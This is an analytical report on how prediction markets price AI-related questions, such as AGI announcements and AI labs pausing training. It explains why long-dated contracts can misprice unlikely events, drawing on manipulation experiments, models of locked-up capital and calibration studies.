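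Polymarket's rules count an announcement by OpenAI or an official representative, and also accept "a consensus of credible reporting" as evidence. ClearMarket grades contracts on how clearly they will resolve. Its *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gives this one a C because the rules name several sources but don't say what happens if they conflict. Suppose an OpenAI executive said in an interview that the company had built AGI, newspapers reported it, and the company then called the remark a personal opinion. Traders could reasonably disagree about who should be paid.

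Prices on differently worded questions suggest that the wording matters a lot. The Information reported that Manifold's traders gave even odds that AGI would arise before 2036 and thought Google DeepMind was the most likely to develop it first. Someone who believed both would be unlikely to give OpenAI a 46% chance of achieving AGI before 2030, but might give it that chance of announcing AGI by then if they expected it to use a generous definition. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different dates and different groups of traders, and Manifold uses play money.

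The Kalshi prices also imply an oddly flat yearly chance of an announcement. If the chance of an announcement is 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, then the chance of one in 2028 or 2029, given that none has come earlier, is (44 − 26) / (100 − 26), or 24%, which is about 13% a year. The same calculation for 2027 gives 13%. People who expect AI to improve every year would normally expect the yearly chance of reaching AGI to rise. A flat rate makes more sense for an announcement that could come at any time for business reasons, though thin trading or the cost of locking up money could also produce it.

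### Policy, company decisions and harm

Contracts on what governments and AI companies will do are fewer and smaller than those on AGI. Orrery's *The market moved* tracks one on whether the US government will remove public access to another model from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gives the terms of a Kalshi contract on pauses by any of four developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported on a Polymarket contract that covered a pause by Anthropic alone. The table compares these contracts with the AGI contracts. A dash means that a price was published without a volume.

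| Subject | What has to happen for Yes to pay | Deadline | Price of Yes | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI announces AGI (Polymarket) | End of 2026 | About 12 cents (June) | $78,000 |
| Capability | OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi) | End of 2029 | 46 cents (June) | $810,000 for all deadlines |
| Company decision | Anthropic pauses training (Polymarket) | End of October 2026 | 40 cents (10 October) | – |
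| Company decision | One of four developers pauses work for safety (Kalshi) | End of 2026 | 13 cents (June) | – |
| Government decision | US removes access to another Anthropic model (Polymarket) | End of 2026 | 31 cents (July) | $10,400 |

The table has no row for harm because none of the 24 contracts at the top of Polymarket's AI list in April was about damage caused by an AI system, such as a cyberattack, an epidemic or a death. Smaller contracts on these subjects may exist, but they did not attract enough trading to appear there. US regulators can also block contracts on some relevant subjects, including terrorism and war.

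The nearest substitute is a financial contract on whether the "AI bubble" will burst by the end of the year. Polymarket gave this a 6% chance on 10 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). A crash would hurt investors, but it could well make AI less dangerous in the short run, since companies would have less money to spend on training. A low price on this contract is therefore not reassuring about the harms that concern AI safety researchers.

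### $230 million on valuations, $124,000 on revenue

Traders also favour familiar subjects in contracts on the AI industry's finances. In *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, an analysis for the data company Dune, Armani (2026) found that contracts on AI companies' valuations had drawn $230 million across Kalshi and Polymarket by August. Contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and gross margin, and on Broadcom's AI revenue, had drawn $124,000, or about $1 for every $1,850 in the valuation contracts.

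The neglected contracts are arguably more informative. A company's revenue from AI shows more directly than its valuation whether spending on chips and data centres is paying off, because valuation also depends on interest rates, fashion and much else. Armani cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of nearly $1 trillion in AI investment for 2026. If that spending isn't paying off, companies will probably build less, and powerful systems may arrive later.

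Some of the imbalance exists because investors who have a view on Nvidia's revenue can buy or sell the company's shares, which trade in far larger amounts than any event contract. The same is true of memory chips. Kalshi's contracts on memory prices had drawn $13,000 in their first weeks, while traders on another platform, Hyperliquid, exchanged $7.16 billion in a single week of perpetual futures linked to memory and storage companies.

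Armani is more positive about contracts on the cost of renting AI chips, which would show fairly directly whether companies had built more computing power than they could use. In mid-August, renting one of Nvidia's B200 chips cost $6.17 an hour, and Polymarket's traders gave a 5% chance that the price would end the year below $3.50. This is a useful forecast of one input to AI progress, but it covers only a few months.

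Even contracts on popular companies can have wide spreads. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* runs until the end of 2027 and had drawn $319,365 by November 2026. Polymarket displayed a 7% chance that Anthropic would be worth between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion when its shares started trading. But Yes cost 11.1 cents and No cost 96.8, so anyone selling Yes would have received about 3.2 cents. Neither a trader who thought the true chance was 4% nor one who thought it was 11% would have had a reason to trade, although the second estimate is nearly three times the first.

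### The contract on Anthropic pausing training

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, presented the text to French readers and asked whether Amodei was changing doctrine. On 10 October, Polymarket posted on social media that there was a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St. told investors in AI infrastructure that this was "far too high" to ignore, because the traders had real money at risk. Neither the post nor the article specified how much money was at risk or what would count as a pause.

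Soon afterwards, Anthropic did delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November in a sequel to the September essay. Lotz (2026) covered the sequel for the news site Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the key passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

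By this account, Anthropic postponed a training run that would otherwise have begun in November. The Polymarket contract's deadline was 31 October, so it should have settled No. Still, anyone who had taken the 40% as a warning that Anthropic might soon slow its training for safety would have been broadly right, though off by a few weeks. The traders may have been reacting to the September essay rather than showing foresight.

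Kalshi's contract on the four developers raises a harder question, because it runs until the end of 2026. It pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons", with *The New York Times* as the source. The case for Yes is that Anthropic put off training to make its model safer, and that the word "any" sets a low bar.

But there are also good arguments for No. Amodei called it a delay, and a company can't pause a training run it hasn't started. In the same essay, he called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The delay was partly meant to protect against theft, which may or may not be a "safety reason". And if *The New York Times* reported a delay without calling it a pause, Kalshi would still have to decide whether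 that was enough.

Read literally, the rule would also cover a single team that stopped one experiment for a week to fix a safety problem, which must happen fairly often at four large AI companies. If traders had expected Kalshi to read the rule that way, the contract would have cost far more than 13 cents in June, so they presumably expected a stricter reading.

A price on a vague contract therefore combines two forecasts: whether the event will happen and whether Kalshi will count it. If there was a 50% chance that some developer would delay training for safety, and a 26% chance that Kalshi would count such a delay as a pause, the contract would be worth 13 cents. It would also be worth 13 cents if there was a 13% chance of an unmistakable pause and no chance of anything ambiguous. A government trying to predict how companies would behave would draw very different conclusions from the two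 cases, but it couldn't tell them apart by the price.

Kalshi's rules for this contract also bar anyone with important non-public information from trading. The ban is reasonable, since employees could otherwise profit from their employers' secrets, and The Information described AI companies as scrambling to stop them. But staff are also the most likely to know that a pause is coming. If the ban works, the price depends on outsiders' guesses, and the market loses much of the scattered private knowledge that is supposed to be its advantage.

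### How little money moves a thin price

Many economists have argued that attempts to manipulate an event market fail quickly because other traders profit by pushing the price back. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 markets on Manifold. For each market, they randomly chose to buy Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buy No until it fell by 5 points, or do nothing. They then compared prices in the first two groups, which the trades had moved 10 points further apart.

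Other traders closed part of the gap, but slowly. It was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Rasooly and Rozzi assigned the markets at random, so differences in the news about each question can't easily explain the gap.

Markets with fewer traders than the median recovered more slowly, closing 17% of the gap in the first week, compared with 33% for the rest. Markets closed 47% of the gap where Metaculus had the same question and 23% where it didn't. This is probably because traders who can see an independent forecast are less inclined to treat the market's own price as evidence. Both differences are statistically weak, but they agree with the model that Rasooly and Rozzi had set out.

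Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. In a follow-up, the researchers moved prices by 4 points in markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. The trades cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most. Prices again moved partway back, but a gap remained throughout the six days for which the researchers had data on every market.

Manifold's pricing formula explains why moving a price can be so cheap. Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. In the simplest version, the program holds *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts and sets the price of Yes at *n* / (*n* + *y*). When someone spends money on Yes, the program turns the money into new Yes/No pairs, keeps the No contracts, and gives the buyer enough Yes contracts to return *y* × *n* to its earlier value.

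Suppose the program starts with 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No contracts, backed by $1,000. Yes costs 50 cents, and raising the price to 55 cents takes about $106. If traders have pushed the price down to 5 cents, doubling it to 10 cents takes about $104. For that money, the buyer receives about 1,463 Yes contracts. If the true chance is 5%, these are worth $73 on average, so doubling the apparent danger has an expected cost of about $31.

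On Kalshi and Polymarket, the cost depends on the order book instead. Their AI contracts may be harder to distort than the markets in the experiment, which averaged 27 traders each when the researchers placed their bets. Polymarket's AGI contract had 504 traders and about $9,000 in liquidity in June. There is no sign that anyone manipulated the AGI or pause contracts, but the researchers' trades were random, so their result also applies to a sincere trader who is badly wrong.

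Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would settle after 2025, noting that very long-run markets "may be relatively easy to manipulate". They also suspect that their trades had lasting effects because most prices still looked plausible after a 5-point shift. For AGI before 2030, a very wide range of prices looks plausible. If a few careless trades moved the price from 46 cents to 36, other traders would have little basis for saying which price was wrong and would have to wait until 2030 to find out.

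## How does locked-up money distort the price of a distant event?

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a specified harm within four years, and a trader believes the chance is 2%. Yes is trading at 15 cents, and the trader can buy No for 85 cents. No has a 98% chance of paying $1, so it will be worth 98 cents on average in four years. If the exchange pays no interest on open positions and government bonds pay 4% a year, 85 cents in bonds would grow to 99.4 cents over the same period. The trader does better with the bonds, so the price of Yes stays at more than seven times what the trader thinks it should be. Kalshi pays interest on open positions, as does Polymarket on some contracts, which reduces this problem.

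### The no-trade band

We can calculate the prices at which a trader will neither buy nor sell. Suppose a risk-neutral trader, who cares only about expected profit, believes the event has probability *q*, could earn a yearly return of *r* elsewhere, and would hold the contract for *T* years until it settles. A dollar invested elsewhere would grow to *G* = (1 + *r*)ᵀ in that time.

A Yes contract costs *p* and pays *q* on average, so it beats the alternative only if *q* is more than *p* × *G*. The trader therefore buys Yes only when

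*p* < *q* / *G*

A No contract costs 1 − *p* and pays 1 − *q* on average. By the same reasoning, the trader buys No only when

*p* > 1 − (1 − *q*) / *G*

The no-trade band is the range between these two prices, where the trader is better off making neither trade. In the four-year example, *G* is 1.04⁴, or about 1.17, and the band runs from 1.7% to 16.2%. If the trader could earn 10% a year, which Maresca takes as the long-run average return on large US companies' shares, the band would run from 1.4% to 33%. The table shows how the band for the same 2% belief widens as money is locked up for longer.

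| Time until settlement | Band if money earns 4% a year elsewhere | Band if it earns 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0% to 2.3% | 2.0% to 2.8% |
| 1 year | 1.9% to 5.8% | 1.8% to 10.9% |
| 4 years | 1.7% to 16.2% | 1.4% to 33.1% |
| 10 years | 1.4% to 33.8% | 0.8% to 62.2% |

The width of the band is 1 − 1/*G*, or 14.5 percentage points for four years at 4%, whatever the trader believes. The trader's belief determines where the band sits. It extends about 7 points either side of the trader's estimate if that estimate is 50%, but 0.3 points below and 14.2 points above if it is 2%.

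The top of the band also hardly depends on how small the risk is. Even a trader certain that the harm would never happen wouldn't buy No until Yes rose above 14.5 cents. A price of 14 cents could therefore persist even if every sceptic in the market thought the risk was zero, so it wouldn't help anyone distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.1% risk.

The same arithmetic applies on a smaller scale to a sports contract. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, whose author is building tools for event-contract investors, compares prices on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl, nine months away. A Yes contract cost 10.5 cents on Polymarket and 8.5 cents on Kalshi. If Kalshi's price was right, a No contract bought on Polymarket for 89.5 cents had an expected profit of 2 cents. Over the nine months, the same money in government debt would have earned about 2.9 cents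 at the article's assumed rate of 4.4% a year.

### What return do traders require?

Bond yields are probably too low a benchmark for the traders who would be best at correcting prices. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, point out that someone who makes 2% on each trade needs only five trades to earn a little over 10%. That trader gives up far more by holding a long-dated contract than an ordinary saver does, so more skilled traders will leave a wider band of prices uncorrected.

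Polymarket's traders seem used to getting their money back quickly. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated the average time between purchase and settlement for each account. The median was 110 days for the tenth of accounts that had bought long shots most heavily, and 19 days for the rest. These figures don't explain why the two groups trade differently, but they suggest that people who mostly avoid long shots, and might be expected to bet against them, rarely wait even a few months for a payout.

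Traders also require a higher return when there is a lot to bet on. In June 2024, for example, Polymarket's price for a Democratic victory in Kentucky in that year's US election was 6.5%, although Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, put the true chance at about 1%. Anyone who bet against it could expect a fairly safe return of 16% a year. Neyman thinks traders passed up this return because they wanted cash available for other bets.

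### Why unlikely events end up overpriced

When payment is delayed, both sides of a contract should be worth less today. In the four-year example, Yes should be worth 1.7 cents and No 83.8 cents, or 85.5 cents for the pair. But a pair can be exchanged for $1 at any time, so the two prices still have to add up to about $1, which is 14.5 cents more than the pair should be worth.

The 14.5 cents can't go to No, because that would raise the price of No to 98.3 cents. Even somebody certain of winning would then earn only 1.7% over four years, too little to justify buying. If the 14.5 cents goes to Yes instead, the price of Yes is 16.2 cents. Anyone who thinks the chance of harm is above 19% will pay that, and so will some people who enjoy a long shot. Yes buyers also need little money, since a hundred Yes contracts cost $16 and the hundred No contracts on the other side cost $84.

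As a reader points out in a comment under Neyman's post, the underlying mistake is that the exchange makes the prices of Yes and No add up to a full dollar, even though a dollar that arrives in a year should cost less than a dollar now. If Yes and No could trade at their discounted values, their ratio would give the right odds, since 1.7 is 2% of 85.5.

In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) model the price of a contract as its expected payoff multiplied by a discount for delay. One of their examples is Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No traded at around 96 cents. A trader who bought No at that price would have made about 4.2% by the end of the year, roughly what bonds paid. Without the discount, the same price would imply a 4% chance of the Second Coming. The discount also covers the risk that the exchange fails or settles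 the contract wrongly, and the difficulty of selling the contract.

Their model also implies that prices will drift without any news. As settlement approaches, the discount shrinks and the near-certain side becomes more expensive. In the four-year example, the top of the band falls from 16.2% to 12.9% after one year, 9.4% after two and 5.8% after three, even if traders still believe the chance is 2%. Somebody watching the price might well conclude that AI was becoming safer, when it had fallen only because settlement was closer.

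### Two models of where the price settles

The no-trade band shows which prices a given trader won't correct, but not what the price will be. A price requires traders who disagree, because if everyone believed the probability was 2% and nobody wanted to gamble, there would be no trades.

*Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) models risk-averse traders who could invest their money elsewhere. Maresca restates the model using ψ = 1 − *e*^(−*rT*), the part of a future dollar's value that a trader loses by waiting *T* years when the annual rate of return is *r*. For four years at 4%, ψ is 14.8 cents. The size of a trader's position depends on their wealth, their risk aversion, and the gap between their own odds and the market's. Waiting reduces the gain the market offers by ψ, whichever side the trader takes.

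At a price of 15 cents, a Yes buyer stands to gain 85 cents, or 70.2 cents after subtracting ψ. A No buyer stands to gain 15 cents, or 0.2 cents after subtracting ψ. The delay costs the Yes buyer about a sixth of the potential gain and the No buyer nearly all of it, which Antweiler calls a money-at-risk asymmetry. The price has to rise until No buyers stand to gain enough to take as many contracts as Yes buyers want. For a likely event the roles are reversed and the price is too low, so in both cases the price moves towards 50%.

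Cautious traders make smaller bets, but caution doesn't change the no-trade band. If we set a trader's position to zero in Antweiler's equation, we get the same two limits as before, because a small enough bet involves hardly any risk.

Page and Clemen reach a similar result with simpler traders, who are risk-neutral and have fixed budgets, as in Manski's model. The only change is that they value a later payout less, perhaps because they have a better investment or are simply impatient to gamble again. Traders decide once, then wait for the outcome. At any given price, traders whose beliefs fall within a certain range stay out. At 15 cents, with four years to go and a required annual return of 4%, everyone who believes the chance is between 0.6% and 17.5% does nothing.

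Suppose a hundred such traders have $100 each. Seventeen put the chance of harm at 0.5%, seventy-eight at 2%, and the other five at 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Their average estimate is 2.8%. If the contract settled tomorrow, the price would be 5 cents, because at that price the five most worried traders would spend their $500 on 10,000 Yes contracts and the other ninety-five would spend their $9,500 on 10,000 No contracts.

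Now suppose that settlement is four years away. The price rises to 15 cents, where only the three most worried traders still want Yes and only the seventeen most sceptical want No. The Yes buyers' $300 and the No buyers' $1,700 each buy 2,000 contracts. The other eighty traders stay out, including everyone who puts the probability at 2%. The price has tripled although nobody has changed their mind, and the money in the market has fallen from $10,000 to $2,000.

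Page and Clemen prove that a small amount of discounting pushes the price towards 50% if, near the price, beliefs closer to 50% are less common than beliefs further from it. This is usually true when traders' beliefs form a single cluster. They also simulated markets of 10,000 traders, with discounts equivalent to locking up money for about 2.5 or 4.5 years at 4% a year. Prices moved towards 50% whether or not the traders were cautious, and the distortion was largest for very likely and very unlikely events.

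Page and Clemen acknowledge that the model clearly fails at extreme prices. It implies that if savings earn 5%, nobody will trade a contract above 95 cents or below 5 cents with a year or more to go. But people did make such trades on Intrade, the exchange that supplied their data. Some of these traders might have accepted unusually low returns, though nobody should accept less than the ordinary interest rate. Page and Clemen suggest that the other trades may come from people who like to gamble or who want to influence how others interpret the price. If so, a price of 2% on a distant event may look accurate but depend on people who aren't trying to forecast it.

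The size of the distortion is also uncertain. Maresca extended Antweiler's model to include shares as an alternative investment, and the extended model predicted a price of 11.5% for an event two years away with a true chance of 5%. But when Maresca simulated such markets with AI traders, the longer wait added only 0.72 points to the average error. The two results are compatible because a trader who thinks the chance is 5%, and who can earn 8% elsewhere over two years, has no reason to trade at any price between 4.6% and 12%. A price near 5% is therefore as stable as one near 12%. Lock-up removes the incentive to correct a wrong price, but something else must first make the price wrong.

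### Can traders avoid the problem by selling early?

Traders don't have to hold a contract until it settles. A trader who buys No at 85 cents could sell as soon as other people realise that Yes is overpriced. To match a 4% return after one year, No only has to rise to 88.4 cents, with Yes falling from 15 cents to 11.6. If Yes fell to 12 cents within two months, the trader would make 3.5%, equivalent to 23% a year. The spread would reduce that profit, but the trade could still be worthwhile.

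Quick trades of this kind can correct a price that has just jumped for no good reason. After Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices at random on Manifold, other traders reversed a little under half of the change within 60 days. Traders can profit well from even a partial reversal if it comes within weeks.

It is different when the price has been wrong for a long time and the seller has to find a buyer. Suppose potential buyers also put the probability at 2% and want 4% a year. After one year, with three still to go, the most they will pay for No is 87.1 cents. Somebody who bought at 85 cents would then make 2.5%, less than bonds would have paid. In general, if later buyers have the same beliefs and required return, the price they will pay is just low enough to cancel the advantage of selling to them. Each owner waits less time, but somebody's money is still locked up for the full four years, and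 the first buyer bears the cost through a lower sale price.

People holding No can get their money out early if those holding Yes give up and want to sell. A No holder can then buy their Yes contracts and exchange each Yes-No pair for $1, which ends the lock-up for both sides without a new investor who is willing to wait. If Yes holders sold at 3 cents after a year, somebody who had paid 85 cents for No would be left with 97 cents, a gain of 14%.

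For this to happen, convincing evidence has to arrive well before settlement. A contract on who will win the 2028 presidential election will probably get such evidence, because most candidates will drop out or lose a primary long before the vote. A contract on an AI law might get it when a committee rejects the bill. But a contract on an AI catastrophe may get very little. Somebody who thought the risk was 20% over four years, spread evenly, should still put it at about 15% for the remaining three after one uneventful year, so they have little reason to sell cheaply.

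Polymarket can release some collateral early when a question has several possible outcomes and exactly one will happen. Gebele and Matthes explain that with three candidates, a No contract on each of the first two is equivalent to $1 plus a Yes contract on the third, so the exchange can pay out the dollar right away. Betting against many long shots at once therefore ties up little money. If thirty minor candidates each trade at 2 cents, buying No on all of them costs $29.40, but the exchange can return $29 immediately, leaving only 40 cents locked up.

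The same method helps much less with AI risk, where the most likely outcome is usually that the harm doesn't happen. Suppose a contract divides the possible harm into two periods, priced at 7 and 8 cents, with "neither" at 85 cents. Someone who buys No on both periods pays $1.85 and gets $1 back. The remaining 85 cents is locked up in "neither", the same amount that No would cost on a single contract covering all four years.

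Traders might also borrow. Another comment on Neyman's post argues that a bank could lend against a nearly certain No contract, so that its owner could make other bets without selling. If such loans became cheap and routine, traders who now demand 10% might accept something close to the bank's interest rate. For the four-year contract, this would lower the top of the band from 33% to about 16%, which is still eight times the trader's belief.

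If no decisive news is likely, selling early at a profit depends on what other people will pay, so the contract becomes a bet on other traders. Contracts on the Second Coming show this unusually clearly because almost everyone agrees about the event itself. Bettors put $3.3 million into the 2025 contract, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). Most of the money went on No, but those bets required other traders to buy Yes.

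Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* quotes Neyman's explanation that Yes buyers were betting that other traders would run short of cash. In a worked example from the discussion under the post, one trader buys No for 97 cents and another buys Yes for 3. In November, the No holder sees a contract on New York's mayoral election at 70 cents and thinks it is worth 85. To free up money for it, the No holder sells at 95 cents and accepts a 2-cent loss. The Yes holder can now sell at 5 cents, a gain of two-thirds, even though neither trader ever thought that Christ would return.

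Some traders may have had other motives for buying Yes. Commenters pointed out that Polymarket pays traders for keeping offers in the order book, and that at extreme prices they have to offer to buy both sides to qualify. Some people may have bought Yes as a joke.

Sethi noted in *Imperfect Information* in February that the price of the 2026 contract had risen from about 2 cents to 4. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reported the lawyer Ted Frank's explanation that Polymarket had listed a second contract on whether the price of the first would pass 5%, and people who had bet on the second were buying the first to push it up. Sethi, quoted by InGame, wrote that the traders were "trying to out-think each other" and that the price movements had nothing to do with collecting information.

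Anyone who bet against the Second Coming in February 2026 could ignore all this and collect $1 less than a year later. A trader who buys No on the AI contract at 85 cents may have to wait four years. If a frightening news story or a second contract pushes Yes to 30 cents, No will be worth 70 cents, and the trader will have lost 18% on paper. Even if they are still confident that the true chance is 2%, they will have to sell for whatever other traders will pay if they need the money before settlement.

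## How accurate have long-dated markets been?

Lock-up should make distant long shots too expensive and distant favourites too cheap. Researchers can check this by grouping settled contracts by price and time remaining, then counting how many in each group paid out. Most studies of this kind find that prices are less reliable further from settlement. It is less clear how much of the problem comes from lock-up. Very few of the contracts studied had more than a year to run.

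### Intrade, 2002–2007

Page and Clemen collected the first large sample. They took 1,883 Intrade markets that opened between August 2002 and February 2007 and dropped those with almost no trading, which left 1,787 markets and 512,612 transactions. Many of the markets' outcomes depended on one another (for example, only one candidate can win a Senate seat), so they grouped related markets into 597 "competitions". They drew ten transactions at random from each competition so that a presidential election with tens of thousands of trades wouldn't dominate the sample.

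Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. The errors were nearly twice as large in political markets, where those contracts paid out 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. These results pool all trades, regardless of how long the contracts had left to run.

Page and Clemen split the data at 100 days before settlement and found that the earlier prices were more biased, in both political and non-political markets. They showed this in graphs but gave no figure for it. Maresca credits them with finding biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points beyond 100 days, and others have repeated the range, but it doesn't appear in the paper's text. It may come from misreading two other results. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, a gap of 4.7 points, but that result combines all horizons. The 10.9% is the payout rate of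 political contracts priced at 20 cents, not their bias.

The curve that Page and Clemen fitted to their data gives a rough idea of the effect of time. If *q* is the true probability and *p* the price, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = 0.94 × [*q* / (1 − *q*)]ᵏ

where *k* is 0.88 minus about 0.001 for each day left. A smaller *k* pulls prices closer to 50 cents. By this formula, a price of 20 cents corresponds to a chance of about 18% on the day of settlement and 12% or 13% with 200 days left. The second figure could be anywhere from 9% to 16%, because the published coefficient is rounded.

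The formula breaks down at longer horizons. With two years left, *k* is 0.15, and an event with a 5% chance would trade at about 38 cents. Maresca made a similar calculation and called errors of that size implausible. The formula describes contracts that mostly lasted a few months, so it is unsuitable for correcting the price of a contract about AI in 2030.

Page and Clemen also tested whether a trader could have profited from the bias. They estimated the bias from markets that opened before mid-January 2005, then tested a strategy for exploiting it on markets that opened later. Buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below would have earned 9.55% on average. A trader who discounts future money at 25% a year would gain nothing from that profit. Page and Clemen consider this rate somewhat high, but think some traders may be that impatient.

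Some evidence from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a research exchange at the University of Iowa, points the other way. *Accuracy and Forecast Standard Error of Prediction Markets* reports that the exchange's markets were accurate at both long and short horizons. Maresca cites a later comparison with 964 polls, in which the market was closer to the election result 74% of the time and clearly beat the polls more than 100 days ahead. But those polls covered only five presidential elections, and polls measure opinion at the time they are taken rather than forecast the result. Iowa also limited stakes to $500. At 4% interest, a trader who waited a year for a payout gave up at most $20, so lock-up probably mattered less there than on a commercial exchange.

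### The same pattern on Kalshi and Polymarket

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measured calibration in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. It summarises each group of trades with a slope, where 1 means that prices match outcomes and a higher value means that prices are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 for trades in the last hour before closing and 1.32 for trades more than a month before closing.

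The effect varied a lot by subject. For contracts more than a month from closing, the slope was 1.74 for sport, 1.73 for politics, 1.37 for weather and 1.20 for finance, but only 0.96 for entertainment. Based on the slope alone, a political contract priced at 10 cents had a true chance of about 2%. But the study excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95, so it doesn't show how well these exchanges price a 1% risk.

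### Estimating the discount from near-certain contracts

These studies show that prices of long-dated contracts are biased, but they don't explain why. Gebele and Matthes tried to isolate the part of the bias due to delayed payment. In their pricing model, if traders are certain that a contract will pay $1 but it trades for less, the difference must be the discount for delay.

They started with about 323,000 Polymarket markets listed by the end of 2025 and kept those that lasted at least two weeks and had one side priced at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They excluded markets where Polymarket releases collateral early. Then they looked at the highest prices for each number of days to settlement, assuming these belonged to the contracts traders doubted least. They checked some contracts by hand, including one on whether the Earth is flat.

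Suppose the highest-priced contracts with 180 days left sell for 98 cents. A buyer who holds one until it pays $1 earns about 4.2% a year. To correct the price of another contract with 180 days left, we divide it by 0.98, so 90 cents becomes 91.8 cents. If traders had any doubt about the flat-Earth contract and others like it, we would wrongly count that doubt as part of the discount for waiting.

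Gebele and Matthes then compared prices with outcomes before and after the correction. The table shows Brier scores and the calibration error, which is the average squared gap between the price and how often contracts at that price paid out.

| Days to settlement | Brier score | Corrected Brier score | Calibration error | Corrected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 0.0323 | 0.0323 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
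| 30–60 | 0.0632 | 0.0630 | 0.0040 | 0.0038 |
| 60–120 | 0.0849 | 0.0847 | 0.0033 | 0.0029 |
| 120–180 | 0.0856 | 0.0849 | 0.0059 | 0.0052 |
| Over 180 | 0.1070 | 0.1063 | 0.0049 | 0.0039 |

The Brier score more than triples between the first row and the last, and the correction hardly changes it. This is because most of a Brier score comes from uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed. If an event has a true chance *q* and the price is *p*, the expected score is

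*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

For an event with a 70% chance, the first term is 0.21. If lock-up lowers the price to 67 cents, the second term adds 0.0009, so correcting the price perfectly would improve the score by less than half a percent.

In the table, biased prices also seem to explain little of the decline in accuracy. From the shortest horizon to the longest, the Brier score rises by 0.075 and the calibration error by 0.002, so bias accounts for only about 2% of the decline. Nearly all the rest arises because the outcomes were more uncertain when people traded at longer horizons.

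Discounting matters much more for prices near certainty. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, the gap between price and average payout grew by about 1.7 cents for every 100 days to settlement, or 6 cents a year. Correcting for discounting removed 48% of this trend when Gebele and Matthes based the discount on the highest price at each horizon, which implied an average return of 3.1% a year. It removed 88% when they used a less extreme cut-off, which implied 6.9%. When they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to others, the correction removed 56% to 93%.

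The lower end of these ranges is safer, because the higher discount rates are more likely to include real doubt about the outcome. The sample could also exaggerate the original trend. Gebele and Matthes removed markets in which a near-certain side later fell sharply, but traders couldn't have identified those markets in advance. The remaining favourites were especially likely to win, which makes their earlier prices look too low.

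Still, a contract on an AI catastrophe would probably be in this part of the price range, with No near $1. On the uncorrected trend, a Yes contract on something that almost certainly won't happen would cost about 6 cents more one year before settlement than at the end. That difference would barely change the exchange's overall Brier score, but it could make a 1% risk look like 7%.

### Long shots lose money even over ten days

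Lock-up can't be the only reason long shots are overpriced. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts that had closed by April 2025, each with at least $1,000 of trading. They recorded the final price and, where possible, the price every 24 hours going back ten days.

For the 6,754 contracts with a price on every day, the average gap between price and outcome shrank steadily as closing approached, then fell steeply on the last day. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. If a 60% loss held at exactly 5 cents, events at that price would have happened only 2% of the time.

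Tying up 95 cents for ten days forfeits about a tenth of a cent in interest, which is far too little to explain these losses. The bias was also about as strong at closing as it had been ten days earlier. Bürgi and colleagues attribute it partly to overoptimism, and found that it was worse for traders who accepted an offer than for those who had posted one. People probably overpay for long shots that settle in 2030 for the same reasons, in addition to any effect of having their money locked up.

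Heavy trading didn't eliminate the bias. The bias was largest in the least-traded fifth of Kalshi contracts but about the same across the other four fifths. Page and Clemen also found no significant link between trading volume and calibration on Intrade. These results are less encouraging than the Asterisk census, which found that more heavily traded long-running contracts were more accurate.

The evidence from Polymarket is less consistent. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* calculated the return on long shots in several ways, including for markets due to close at least 30 days before its data ended. Pooling all purchases gave a loss of about 23%, while weighting contracts equally gave a gain of 2% and weighting events equally gave a gain of 11%. The losses were apparently concentrated in heavily bought contracts, so they may not apply to an obscure contract on AI.

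### Are distant questions simply harder?

In a market on a tennis final between two equally good players, each player's contract might trade at 50 cents a month before the match, and the winner's at $1 afterwards. The Brier score improves from 0.25 to zero, even though the earlier price was right. Errors may therefore shrink as settlement approaches simply because people have learned more.

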